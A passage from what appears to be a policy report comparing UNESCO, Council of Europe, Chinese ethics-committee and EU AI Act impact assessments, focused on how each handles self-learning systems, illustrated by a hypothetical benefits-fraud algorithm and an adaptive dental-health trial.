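Only one question in the questionnaire directly concerns learning after launch. In the section on human oversight, the team states whether the model evolves or acquires abilities "from interacting with data in the field". This wording is broad enough to cover both monthly retraining and continuous learning. But no follow-up question deals with what the model may learn, who approves a new version or how much a score may change.

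In the questionnaire, the team also reports whether anyone has retested the system since launch, how often it will retest the system, and which components it will test. It considers whether the data in use may differ from the training data in a way that harms certain groups, which covers one kind of drift. It also explains how it would notice if someone had corrupted the training data, a question that would have been relevant to Microsoft's chatbot Tay. The questionnaire does not cover cases where the system's own selections distort the data without any attack.

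UNESCO calls the assessment a living document and says organisations should revisit it "at regular intervals" after launch. It does not specify an interval, or any event or measured threshold that would require a reassessment. The benefits office could comply by reviewing its answers every five years, even though its system would be retrained 60 times in that period.

### The Council of Europe's method

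HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's governing body, the Committee of Ministers, approved the general procedure in February 2025 and a first set of detailed questions a year later. Both appear in *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (Council of Europe, 2026). Public bodies and companies can use all or part of the method.

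The assessment starts with an analysis of the context, in which the team examines risk factors in the area where it will use the system, in how developers built it and in the conditions of use. The team then makes a rough estimate of who might suffer harm. "Zero questions" cover whether existing procedures could solve the problem better, what additional risk AI would bring, and whether the organisation has the staff and money to control that risk. The team can end the assessment at this point if the risks are negligible, or abandon the system if it is incompatible with human rights.

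If the risks are significant, the team may involve the people affected. The Council of Europe recommends paying attention to those who face the greatest risk or have little influence, but lets the organisation decide whether to consult them. The April 2026 edition did not include the detailed questions for this stage, which the Council of Europe planned to adopt later that year.

The team next works out how each harm could occur and rates its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. UNESCO uses almost the same categories, but this is weak evidence that they are the best way to rate harm, because the two methods share a source. The Alan Turing Institute drafted the original proposal for HUDERIA, and UNESCO adapted its tables for gravity and remediability from the institute's work.

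HUDERIA adds a useful measure, the proportion of a group that suffers a harm, which the Council of Europe calls the group's level of exposure. Suppose that 1,000 of the office's 20,000 households have recently moved and receive 60 of the month's 140 wrong flags. Their exposure is 6 per cent a month, while the other 19,000 households, with 80 wrong flags, have an exposure of 0.4 per cent. A single likelihood rating for all tenants would hide this fourteenfold difference.

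Finally, the team writes a plan that should avoid each harm if possible, and otherwise reduce it, restore people to their previous situation or compensate them, in that order of preference. The benefits office could avoid most of the harm by paying benefits throughout the investigation. It could reduce the harm by finishing investigations in two weeks, or restore a family's situation by paying its rent arrears before the landlord gives notice. If the family still lost its home, the office could compensate it.

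### Repeated review

The Council of Europe treats the first assessment as the start of a process that continues until the organisation retires the system. New laws, changes in people's behaviour and new ways of recording data can make a review necessary. Investigators who start to count late forms as irregularities, for example, would be recording data in a new way.

HUDERIA's questions about learning go further than UNESCO's, although one is narrower and covers only systems that learn from data "in real time (or near real time)". The Council of Europe warns that such adaptation can introduce or amplify bias. An office that retrains its system once a month could argue that that question does not apply to it. Others still would, including one on whether the office regularly re-evaluates the system as the world changes.

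| | UNESCO, 2023 | Council of Europe, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning after launch | One question, broad enough for monthly retraining | A question on learning in or near real time, with a list of risks |
| Drift | Possible differences between training data and data in use | Sudden changes in the data, and regular re-evaluation |
| When to review | "Regular intervals" after launch | In each phase of the system's life, and more often if conditions change quickly |
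| Events that call for a new assessment | None specified | A new use or a change in the system's function, with other triggers up to the organisation |

The Council of Europe deliberately leaves the exact thresholds and triggers open. As under the Canadian rules, it is unclear whether a doubling of wrong flags on families who recently moved would count as a change of function. The office would have to set its own limit, such as the 40 wrong flags a month suggested earlier.

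### The trial in Ukraine

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation tried out HUDERIA with companies in 2024 and 2025. Their products included a video analysis platform, a fitness app, a career-planning system and software that fills in doctors' reports. Leslie and Klymchuk write in *From Treaty to Practice* that each company worked with a mentor who had legal expertise. The participants asked for basic training in human rights, help checking compliance with the EU's AI Act at the same time, and more examples of how severe a harm is for different groups.

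The request for examples points to a weakness in the ratings. If companies with mentors were unsure how to judge severity, two city offices without mentors may well rate the same harm differently.

Leslie and Klymchuk conclude that such assessments lead to better products, but they give no example of a harm the trial uncovered or a product a company changed because of it. They also have an interest in the method's success, since Leslie helped develop it and Klymchuk advises the ministry's leadership. The trial is evidence that companies can carry out the procedure with support, but it does not show whether the procedure protects people.

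The trial also reveals little about self-learning systems, because the committee that developed HUDERIA didn't adopt the final questions on learning and drift until November 2025, after the trial. By then, Ukraine had added the method to its AI Sandbox, a programme in which companies can get expert help with their products, so results from the sandbox may eventually be more informative. The Council of Europe has concentrated on training. About 90 people attended its first course in Strasbourg in June 2025, according to its *AI Risk and Impact Assessment*.

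### The Human Rights Council's resolution

Support for assessment has also grown at the United Nations. On 6 October 2026 the Human Rights Council, a UN body of elected member states, adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, it is the Council's first detailed resolution solely on AI and human rights.

In the preamble, the Council calls for human rights due diligence and impact assessment to help states and businesses identify and address the harmful effects of AI. Due diligence here means continually working to find, prevent and remedy harm to people's rights. The Council also supports human oversight and effective remedies. In the operative paragraphs, it calls on states to consider human rights when they write their own AI rules and to act against negative effects.

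The resolution is a sign of broad political agreement, but the Council's resolutions do not legally bind states. A preamble gives a resolution's background and reasons, so a call for assessment there carries less weight than a request in the operative part. The Institute for Ethics in AI welcomed the text but thought it fell short in several ways.

The UN's human rights office, OHCHR, asked states in a report to check AI systems throughout their life cycle, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. It also recommended independent assessments, public registers of the systems that governments use, and a right to challenge decisions made with AI, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*.

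### Do voluntary questionnaires change anything?

An organisation can fill in either questionnaire, find a serious harm and use the system anyway. It can also avoid finding the harm, because the people who run the project rate their own work. UNESCO acknowledges that severity partly depends on "the arbitrary judgement of project teams". It encourages but doesn't require governments to publish their completed assessments, which would let critics check the ratings.

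OHCHR's advice suggests that the problem is particularly serious in public procurement, where UNESCO's questionnaire is meant to help. According to CADE, OHCHR considers procurement a major gap because the rules may lack strong standards on human rights, transparency and accountability. A United Nations working group also found significant gaps in the laws on buying and using AI in ways that respect human rights.

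UNESCO favours a flexible tool, arguing that no single set of instructions could suit every country or purchase. Legal systems differ, buyers don't always own the data, and a finished product raises different questions from a custom-built one. UNESCO also wants officials to have room to reflect on ethical problems, and a rigid form could encourage them to tick boxes instead. The Council of Europe similarly wants organisations to be able to combine its method with their existing procedures.

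These are good reasons to let organisations decide who answers which question and how much detail they need, but weaker reasons for leaving out a rule on reassessment. UNESCO could have required every team to publish how often it would reassess its system and which events would trigger an earlier assessment. A small town and a national ministry could then set different rules for themselves, and outsiders could check whether they kept to them.

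Although the questionnaire is voluntary, a buyer can make its answers binding on the supplier by writing them into the contract. The city could require the software company to submit every new version for testing, keep the previous version available and forfeit part of its fee if it releases a version without approval.

The contract would do less to control the city. If the office ignored its own limit on wrong flags, the company would have little reason to object, and the tenants are not parties to the contract. The tenants would need a law that gives them rights against the city, or an outside body with the power to stop the system.

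## Review by ethics committees, 2023 to 2026

An ethics committee can stop a project, unlike the questionnaires from UNESCO and the Council of Europe. The project team still describes its plans and their risks, but the committee then approves the work, demands changes or refuses permission. This kind of review comes from medical research, where international guidelines such as the Declaration of Helsinki require an independent committee to review a study on people before it starts. China has applied it to AI since 2023 and issued special rules for AI in 2026.

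### Who needs a committee in China

China's general rules on science and technology ethics reviews took effect in December 2023. They cover research on people and animals, and other work that may create ethical risks for health, the environment or public order. Universities, hospitals, research institutes and companies that work in fields such as medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if their research touches on ethically sensitive areas. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the rules into English as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025).

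Ten government bodies led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued the AI rules in early April 2026, with immediate effect. According to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, they cover AI research, development and other activities that may pose risks to things such as human dignity, health or public order. The August 2025 draft, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), required a committee only from organisations with the means to run one. The final rules dropped this condition and refer to the 2023 requirement instead. An organisation without a suitable committee must apply to an outside "service centre", which local authorities or ministries supervise.

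A committee needs at least seven members, including experts in AI technology, AI applications, ethics and law. Some members must come from other organisations, but the rules don't specify how many. The rules also don't reserve a seat for people the technology will affect. Approval requires the votes of two-thirds of the members present.

Suppose the company that sells the benefits software has a committee of five employees and two outsiders. If all seven attend, the employees have 71 per cent of the votes, enough to approve the system even if both outsiders object. With four employees and three outsiders, the employees would have 57 per cent, too few to approve it without an outsider's support.

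### What the committee examines

The applicant describes the algorithm, the sources of its data, the planned tests, the expected uses and the people concerned. The application also includes a risk assessment, with plans for monitoring and emergencies. The draft had also asked applicants to assess misuse and abuse of the technology, but the final text mentions only its expected use. The change is regrettable because deliberate misuse can ruin a system that learns from its users, as happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

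The committee then applies six criteria:

- **Well-being:** whether the work has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- **Fairness:** whether the choice of training data and the design are reasonable, and what the applicant has done to prevent discrimination.
- **Control:** whether the system copes with unusual conditions, whether users can intervene, and whether there is a plan for continuous monitoring.
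- **Transparency:** whether the applicant discloses the system's purpose, logic and risks.
- **Accountability:** whether logs make it possible to trace what happened at each stage.
- **Privacy:** whether the applicant protects personal data, a criterion that the draft did not list separately.

None of the criteria covers learning after launch, but several could help reveal the problems it causes. Under the fairness criterion, a committee could ask the benefits software company where its training records come from, and learn that they cover only households the system itself selected. Under the control criterion, it could ask who tests each monthly version. Because the criteria contain no measurable limits, both checks depend on a committee member who knows what to ask. Zhu (2026) reports in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* that Wei Yiming, who chairs an expert committee on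 ethics in China's industrial and IT sector, wants to turn the principles into quantifiable indicators.

### Procedures and time limits

| Procedure | When it applies | Who decides | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Projects that do not qualify for a faster procedure | A meeting of at least five committee members | 30 days, longer in complex cases |
| Simplified | Risks no greater than those of daily life, small changes to an approved plan, or follow-up of a project without major changes | At least two members chosen by the chair | 30 days |
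| Emergency | Public emergencies | The committee, with specialists in the field | 72 hours, with 36 hours for the committee's part if outside experts must also look at the project |
| Expert re-examination | Listed activities that have passed the first review | An outside panel with at least five specialists | A further 30 days |

In the simplified procedure, any doubt, disagreement or negative opinion sends the project to a full meeting. The 2023 rules also forbid organisations from using an emergency as an excuse to avoid review or lower its standards.

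An applicant who disagrees with the decision has three working days to appeal, and if the grounds are sufficient, the committee must decide again within seven. The rules allow only the applicant to appeal, so a tenant could report a violation but could not appeal against an approval.

### Activities that need outside experts

The AI rules list three activities for which the committee's own approval is not enough. They are the development of:

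1. systems that closely combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
2. algorithms and applications that can mobilise the public or influence its opinions;
3. highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

All three were already among the seven activities on the 2023 list, along with research such as clinical studies of brain implants. The outside panel checks whether the committee followed the law and assessed the risks reasonably. Committee members may not sit on a panel that re-examines their own committee's decision. At least two-thirds of the panel must agree, and the committee then makes its final decision based on the panel's opinion.

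A project can skip re-examination if it already needs a registration or permit that takes ethics into account. This exemption covers fields such as generative AI and recommendation algorithms. MIIT's explanation of the rules, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), presents the exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The exemption avoids duplicate work if the other authority examines ethics as thoroughly as the panel would, but the rules do not require this.

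The category of highly autonomous decision systems nearly combines how a system behaves with how seriously it can affect people, but the behaviour it covers is autonomy rather than learning. An insulin pump that sets its own doses using a locked algorithm would probably need re-examination, while a self-learning system that only advises doctors might not. The benefits system would probably not need re-examination either, because investigators decide each case and the immediate harm is a loss of income. A family that loses its home may well become ill, but the rules do not specify whether such indirect effects count.

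### Follow-up after approval

The final rules kept the draft's intervals for follow-up review, which are generally no more than twelve months, or six for listed activities. Both are long for a system that retrains every month. Suppose a committee approves the benefits system in January, and the February version makes 60 wrong flags a month on families who recently moved, up from 30. If nobody reports the change, a review at the end of June would come after 150 extra wrong flags, and one at the end of December after 330.

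The rules also require the project leader to promptly report any change in the ethical risks, and the committee can then suspend the work or review it again. This trigger for reassessment suits self-learning systems better than one that depends on a change in the system's function, because the wrong flags would count even if the software still did the same job. But the leader first has to notice them, which a committee could ensure by requiring a monthly count of wrong flags and a report whenever the count exceeds 40.

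Without such a condition, the follow-up may be superficial. A project qualifies for the simplified procedure if it has had no major adjustments, and a company could describe each retraining as minor. Two committee members might then approve a system even though twelve small changes have together made it much worse for some families.

It is also unclear how far the rules apply once a product is in use. They regulate scientific and technological activities, and all three listed activities concern development. The software company could argue that its project ended when it delivered the system to the city, while a regulator could reply that a system that retrains every month is still in development. But the city's practice of suspending payments during an investigation is not AI development under any interpretation. The committee would consider this practice only as part of the system's expected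 use, and could not easily intervene if the city adopted it later.

### A trial in which the algorithm learns

Medical researchers also have to obtain approval for algorithms that will change during a study. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes one such study, a trial of Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth better. An earlier version, *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), reports that 79 people took part for 70 days each.

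Twice a day, an hour before a participant usually brushed their teeth, the algorithm decided whether to send an encouraging message. Sensors in an electric toothbrush recorded how well the person then brushed. The algorithm updated its estimates of when messages help once a week, so each participant encountered about ten versions of it.

The researchers could not have tested the tenth version before the trial, but they could decide in advance how the algorithm would learn and what it was allowed to do. It chose partly at random, and the researchers kept its choices within a fixed range, as *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains. The algorithm therefore kept collecting data on both sending a message and not sending one. Random inspections would serve the same purpose for the benefits office. According to *A Deployed Online Reinforcement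 Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024), the algorithm also had to run without adjustments by staff so that other researchers could replicate the trial. A committee can approve such a procedure in advance, much as the FDA approves a change plan for a medical device.

The team sorted possible problems into three levels. Red problems, such as an unreasonable number of messages, could affect participants directly or ruin the data, and needed immediate attention. Yellow problems interfered with the algorithm's ability to learn or adapt to the person. Green problems only needed documentation, so that researchers could account for them in their analysis.

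The system also had fallback rules for failures. Every morning it prepared a backup schedule of messages for the rest of each participant's trial, and the app used the last saved schedule if it lost contact. If the system could not prepare a schedule, it sent each message with a probability of 50 per cent. It stored faulty data but did not learn from them.

The team needed all three rules. The algorithm crashed twice, for example, and participants received messages from their saved schedules until it was running again the next day. Early in the trial, staff also noticed a problem that the alarms did not cover: very few participants had any messages scheduled. The algorithm was working, but another part of the software had not waited for all the schedules and had sent some participants blank ones.

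In a second trial, which tested MiWaves, an app for young adults who use cannabis, staff removed some fraudulent participants but the algorithm's list still included them. As a result, one person received the treatment option meant for another. This does little harm when the treatment is a phone message, but a similar mix-up at the benefits office could suspend the wrong family's payments.

These checks mostly establish whether the software is working as intended. They are useful because failures can spread "rapidly and silently", as *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) warns of such systems. But the benefits system could work as intended and still flag more and more families who have moved, so its committee would also need figures on how each group fares. The benefits system would also need a different fallback. Deciding at random is reasonable for a message about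 brushing, but if the benefits system fails, the office should keep paying.

### Can participants consent to an algorithm that changes?

Participants in a medical trial can usually refuse or leave, so researchers must tell them if the risks change. *Ethical oversight of AI-driven paediatric trials* proposes asking for consent again when researchers retrain a model in a way that meaningfully alters its risks, decisions or use of data. If the model turns out to treat a group unfairly, the researchers should tell the members of that group and let them withdraw.

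For Oralytics, seeking new consent after every weekly update would have meant asking each participant about ten times, probably without telling them anything useful. It makes more sense to explain at the start that the algorithm will learn within certain limits, and to ask again if it exceeds them or if the limits change. This does not work for the benefits office, because a tenant who needs the benefit to pay rent cannot freely refuse the system that checks the claim. The committee therefore has to judge whether the risk is acceptable without relying on the tenants' consent.

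### What committees miss

*Artificial intelligence-related health research*, a World Health Organization (WHO) report published in July 2026, expresses doubt about how well existing ethics committees can supervise AI research. Committees assess a study before it begins, but bias and other problems may appear only later. They are also supposed to review ongoing studies at regular intervals, but many neglect this because they lack the resources. Their members are often volunteers, and may resort to ticking boxes when there are too many applications. When WHO evaluated its own ethics committee, it also found problems with timeliness, resources and monitoring.

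One of WHO's examples shows how a lack of expertise can affect a review. Researchers wanted to find signs of depression in the voices of 25 adolescents who were already receiving psychiatric treatment, and a company would analyse the recordings with machine learning. The committee asked sensible questions about who would own the resulting tool, who could use the recordings and what would happen to them afterwards. WHO lists others the committee could have raised, including whether 25 participants were enough, whether the results would apply to anyone else, and how the researchers would obtain meaningful consent from such vulnerable patients. A tool based on so few patients could easily fail when used on others.

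Much AI development never reaches an ethics committee. Companies may classify it as product improvement instead of research on people, and committees may accept this. WHO describes a supplier of electronic health records that developed a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and quickly released it to hospitals. Independent researchers later found that the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alarm for nearly one in five hospital patients. The company disputed the findings but eventually released a revised model. An ethics committee could have asked for a test in ordinary hospital conditions before the release, though it might not have discovered the errors.

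### Can a company's own committee say no?

Members of a committee inside a company know the software, can inspect confidential code and can meet at short notice. But their employer funds the committee, and they may harm their careers if they block an important product. The Chinese rules require organisations to let their committees work independently, and members with a conflict of interest must withdraw. If every employee who benefits from the product's success had to withdraw, a small company might have too few members left to vote.

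WHO warns that company committees can be "a poor substitute" for independent ones. It adds that many large technology companies have disbanded their AI ethics teams in recent years or given them lower priority. An outside committee is harder for a company to abolish, but it may depend on fees. If applicants can choose between several such committees, they may prefer the least demanding one.

China's service centres also work on commission, so the same problem could arise there, though government supervision should reduce it. Unlike the draft, the final rules also prohibit a centre from conducting both the first review and the re-examination of the same project.

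### When the state's aims are among the criteria

An ethics committee that is independent of the company may not be independent of the government. According to CSET, one purpose of the draft AI rules was to prevent technology from undermining the "Communist Party-led social order". The final rules still include risks to public order, and one of the three activities they list is developing systems that can influence public opinion.

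Suppose a developer builds an app that helps tenants compare letters from the benefits office and organise a joint complaint about suspended payments. The rules could subject this app to a stricter review than the system that suspends the payments. The app could need re-examination by outside experts because it can mobilise people, while the payment system might need only the committee's approval.

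Committees have legitimate reasons to examine systems that influence opinion, since an app that secretly manipulates its users can harm them regardless of their government's views. Re-examination is also not a ban. However, a committee can use the same criterion to stop manipulation and to suppress criticism, and outsiders may be unable to tell which it has done. The rules require committees to give applicants reasons for a refusal, but not to publish them.

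The state also has an interest in approving projects. MIIT both promotes the AI industry and supervises its ethics, and expert panels must consider the needs of China's technological development. A panel might therefore be too lenient with a profitable product and too strict with one that helps people criticise officials.

### Outside committees and registers

WHO suggests that governments check whether company committees really judge independently. Countries with little AI-related health research could set up a single specialised committee, alone or with their neighbours, instead of expecting every hospital to have its own experts. WHO also wants committees to consider including people with experience of the condition or situation concerned, which for the benefits system would mean a tenant.

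Committees could also require better information. WHO suggests documents such as a risk assessment, an evaluation of the training data and an assessment of the wider effects on society. An impact assessment would then give people outside the project team the evidence they need to make a decision. But WHO advises against sending every AI project to the existing committees, because the number of cases could overwhelm them. It would rather have committees share the work with funders, regulators and other bodies, some of which do not exist yet. This is realistic, but bodies that are only partly responsible could each assume that another is monitoring the system after launch.

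China uses a national register to supervise its committees. Organisations must register each committee within 30 days of setting it up and each listed project within 30 days of its approval, and report on both by 31 March every year. These reports could help the authorities find committees that approve everything or never follow up. However, the rules do not require the register to be public, and an ordinary project such as the benefits system would not have its own entry.

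It is too early to know whether the Chinese committees often refuse or stop AI projects. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that MIIT launched a pilot programme for the new reviews only in May 2026, in selected provinces and cities. The first annual reports to cover the AI rules are due in March 2027. Outsiders could start to judge whether the committees use their power if the authorities published the number of refusals, the conditions that committees imposed and the projects they later suspended.

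## The European Union's fundamental rights impact assessment, 2024 to 2026

The EU's AI Act requires certain deployers to assess for themselves how an AI system will affect people's rights, including privacy, equal treatment and access to social assistance. After this fundamental rights impact assessment, they may use the system without anyone's approval, whereas China's rules require a committee to approve an AI project before it goes ahead. The EU duty applies from December 2027, but deployers can already see what it will involve.

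### Who has to assess

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. The requirement applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, are exempt.

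The benefits office would have to assess its system because it is a public body and the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems that help authorities grant, reduce or withdraw benefits. CERRE's fictional retailer, which ranks job applicants, would not have to do so because it is a private employer, although its software is also high-risk. An applicant whom the software wrongly rejects may lose more income than a tenant whose benefit stops for six weeks.

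Hospitals are partly exempt as well. Article 27 covers only systems listed in Annex III, while AI in medical devices is usually high-risk under separate product safety rules. A public hospital would have to assess a system that ranks emergency patients, but probably not one that suggests doses of anaesthetic.

*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) traces how lawmakers narrowed the duty during the negotiations. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises both the limited scope and the minimal procedural safeguards. There is a good reason to start with public bodies, since a tenant cannot get housing benefit anywhere else. But a job applicant also has little choice when every large retailer uses the same ranking software.

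### What the deployer has to describe

Article 27 lists six things the assessment must contain. The table gives possible answers for the benefits office and shows which ones monthly retraining could make out of date.

| The deployer describes | The benefits office's answer | Can retraining change it? |
|---|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | Ranking claims for investigation | No |
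| How long and how often it will use the system | Every month until the contract ends | No |
| The groups of people likely to be affected | All claimants, especially families who recently moved | Yes, if a new version starts to flag another group |
| The specific risks of harm to these groups, using the provider's information | Needless suspensions, rent arrears, loss of a home | Yes, if errors become more common or affect different people |
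| How people will oversee the system | An investigator examines every flagged claim | No |
| What it will do if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | It pays the withheld money and hears complaints | No |

An office could complete all six items of the EU assessment without explaining why it needs the AI system or considering whether a fixed checklist would do instead. UNESCO's questionnaire and the Council of Europe's method both include these questions near the beginning.

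The last item also concerns what happens after a risk has become real, as the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* shows. The benefits office could answer that it repays the withheld money after six weeks, but the landlord may have given notice by then. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI), whose members are public bodies that promote human rights, recommends in its *Statement on ensuring effective Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (2025) that prevention be the main purpose.

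### Notification and updates

After the assessment, the deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the AI Act. Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to wait for a reply. Public authorities must also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database. Under the 2026 amendments, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can request documents through the market surveillance authority, which should respond without undue delay.

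The duty applies to the first use of a system. If the deployer later "considers that any of the elements" has changed or is out of date, it must take steps to update the information. This is the main rule in Article 27 for self-learning systems. It covers every element of the assessment, but it is weak because the deployer decides whether anything has changed.

It is broad because it covers changes in the effects on people, even if the software's function stays the same. If wrong flags on families that recently moved rise from 30 to 60 a month, the fourth item in the table is out of date, even if the provider's change plan covers the retraining.

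The rule is weak because it depends on what the deployer "considers". An office that keeps only a total will see wrong flags fall from 150 to 140 and have no reason to update anything, even if wrong flags have increased for families who recently moved. It would notice that increase, and have to act, if it counted those families separately. Deployers therefore have a reason not to look too closely, unless the regulator asks how they monitor each group.

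Updating the information also involves less than doing a new assessment. The office could change "30" to "60" in its file and keep using the system. Article 27 sets no level of harm at which the office must stop using the system, and does not clearly require the office to send the updated version to the regulator.

Deployers may rely on earlier assessments "in similar cases", including assessments by the provider. For a locked system, this saves work with little drawback. If two cities use the same fixed scoring rule for similar tenants, the second can learn much from the first city's assessment. But copies of a self-learning system become different as they learn, so the second city can reuse only the description of the software and needs its own figures on which tenants its copy wrongly flags.

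### The postponement

The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027, along with most other rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. Lawmakers explained that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, and that compliance would cost more than they had expected.

The European standards bodies missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, that month and were still working on the rest.

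This argument supports postponing the provider's duties more than the deployer's. The benefits office can find out what happens to a family that misses two payments without a technical standard. But it needs the provider's information about the system's risks, and the provider's duty to supply it also starts only in December 2027. The office had no official form to fill in either. If Article 27 had applied in August 2026, many offices would probably have produced hurried assessments with large gaps.

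The case for lighter duties is strongest for small deployers. A town with three benefits officers may have no human rights lawyer, and it must already assess data protection effects. If it spends weeks on paperwork, claimants may wait longer for their money. But the Polytechnic University of Turin's *FRIA model* (2025) reports that, in tests of an assessment method in Catalonia, a first round took limited effort and needed no long checklist. One of the university's own professors led that work, so other deployers should confirm the result.

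The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) also welcomed simpler rules, but its director said they should "not" come "at the expense of fundamental rights" (FRA, 2025). During the 16-month postponement, the benefits office would retrain its system 16 times and needlessly suspend 2,400 payments, if such suspensions stayed at 150 a month. An assessment would not necessarily prevent these suspensions, but the office has no reason to wait until December 2027 to examine its suspension policy.

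### Systems already in use

High-risk systems that were on the market before the rules apply may stay outside them for longer, because the Act gives them a grace period as long as their design does not change significantly. According to the 2026 regulation, this covers a whole type and model. A provider that lawfully sells one copy before the deadline can keep selling copies of the same type without additional obligations if the design stays the same.

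This works reasonably well for a locked product, because a copy sold in 2028 behaves like one sold in 2027. But a self-learning system's behaviour can change while its design stays the same. Suppose the benefits software goes on sale in October 2027. By the end of 2028 it will have been retrained more than a dozen times. The provider could argue that the design has not changed because the software uses the same indicators and training method. Critics could reply that a system which now flags different people has changed significantly, and the regulation does not settle the question.

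The Act as adopted in 2024 set a deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which limits the problem for the benefits office. It set no deadline for a bank's credit-scoring system.

### The draft template

On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft of the form that deployers will have to use. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU's rights agency, and anyone may comment until 15 January 2027. Deployers had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer to test it on one of their own systems. The Commission also plans an online version that will guide deployers through the questions.

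The form follows the six items in Article 27. A draft explanatory notice covers which deployers must carry out an assessment, when, and how their duty relates to the provider's. The timing and the relation to the provider's duty matter most for self-learning systems, because Article 27 doesn't mention learning or retraining.

The final form could make the duty to update easier to enforce by asking every deployer of a self-learning system to state in advance what would trigger a reassessment. The benefits office might enter "more than 40 wrong flags in a month on families who recently moved". A regulator could then ask for the monthly counts and compare them with the limit. Without such an entry, the regulator would have to show that the office "considered" its information out of date, which is hard to prove.

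Volunteer deployers with a self-learning system could also test this by filling in the draft for one version and again for the version three months later, then checking whether any answer changes. If wrong flags on one group double and every answer stays the same, the questions are too general.

### How to rate the harm to a right

Article 27 requires a description of the risks but gives no scale for measuring them. The most fully developed scale comes from Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin. He led the work on the model that the Catalan data protection authority presented in January 2025, and wrote a guide for EU-funded researchers, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026). The two methods are similar because they share an author, so their similarity does not show that independent experts agree.

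The assessor first lists the rights that the system may affect and then rates each one separately. There are four levels: low, medium, high and very high. The ratings in DPD en Xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a form from the Catalan network of data protection officers, build on each other as follows:

1. **Likelihood** combines the probability of the harm with exposure, which concerns how many of the people in question it could reach.
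2. **Severity** combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to overcome it and reverse its effects.
3. **Overall risk** combines likelihood with severity.

The assessor then chooses safeguards and rates the risk to the right again. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, explains that the Catalan authority's free software, published in October 2026, recalculates the risk that remains after the safeguards. The authority warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. If an office underestimates the probability of harm, its report will be wrong.

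The 2026 guide doesn't turn the ratings into a total score or average them across rights, according to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an assessor examines ten rights, and two have a high risk while the other eight have a low one. If low counts as 1 and high as 3, the average is

(8 × 1 + 2 × 3) / 10 = 1.4

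which is closest to "low". The assessor could reduce the average further by adding more rights that the system hardly affects. Canada's total score has a similar weakness.

Mantelero also argues that assessors should not trade rights off against one another. European law still allows limits on most rights if they have a legal basis and are necessary and proportionate, but the office has to justify each limit separately. It cannot, for example, excuse rent arrears by pointing to excellent data security.

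### Two rights in the benefits office

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises a right to housing assistance for people who lack sufficient resources, and a right to respect for private life. The benefits system affects both, because a needless suspension interrupts the assistance and a needless investigation exposes a family's bank statements and sometimes its home.

The example rates the risk for the 1,000 families who recently moved, of whom 30 are wrongly flagged each month. If no family is flagged twice, that is 360 a year, or 36 per cent of the group, which counts here as medium exposure. More than half would count as high. The safeguard is to keep paying the benefit until an investigator establishes an irregularity.

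The ratings are assumptions, and so is the rule for combining them, which takes the level halfway between two ratings and rounds up.

| | Housing assistance, before | Housing assistance, after | Private life, before | Private life, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Very high | Low | Very high | Very high |
| Exposure | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Likelihood** | High | Low | High | High |
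| Gravity | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Effort to reverse | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| **Severity** | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| **Overall risk** | High | Medium | High | High |

The safeguard lowers the risk to housing assistance because families no longer lose money while they wait. Some risk remains because an investigator may still wrongly stop the benefit, and a family that loses its home as a result suffers as much as before. The safeguard does not reduce the risk to private life, because the same families still hand over the same records.

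The office therefore needs a second safeguard. It could ask only for the document that concerns the doubtful entry, visit homes only if the document leaves serious doubt, and promptly delete the records of honest families. If this reduced both gravity and effort to low, the overall risk to private life would fall to medium. Averaging the risks to the two rights would have shown an improvement after the first safeguard and made the second seem less urgent.

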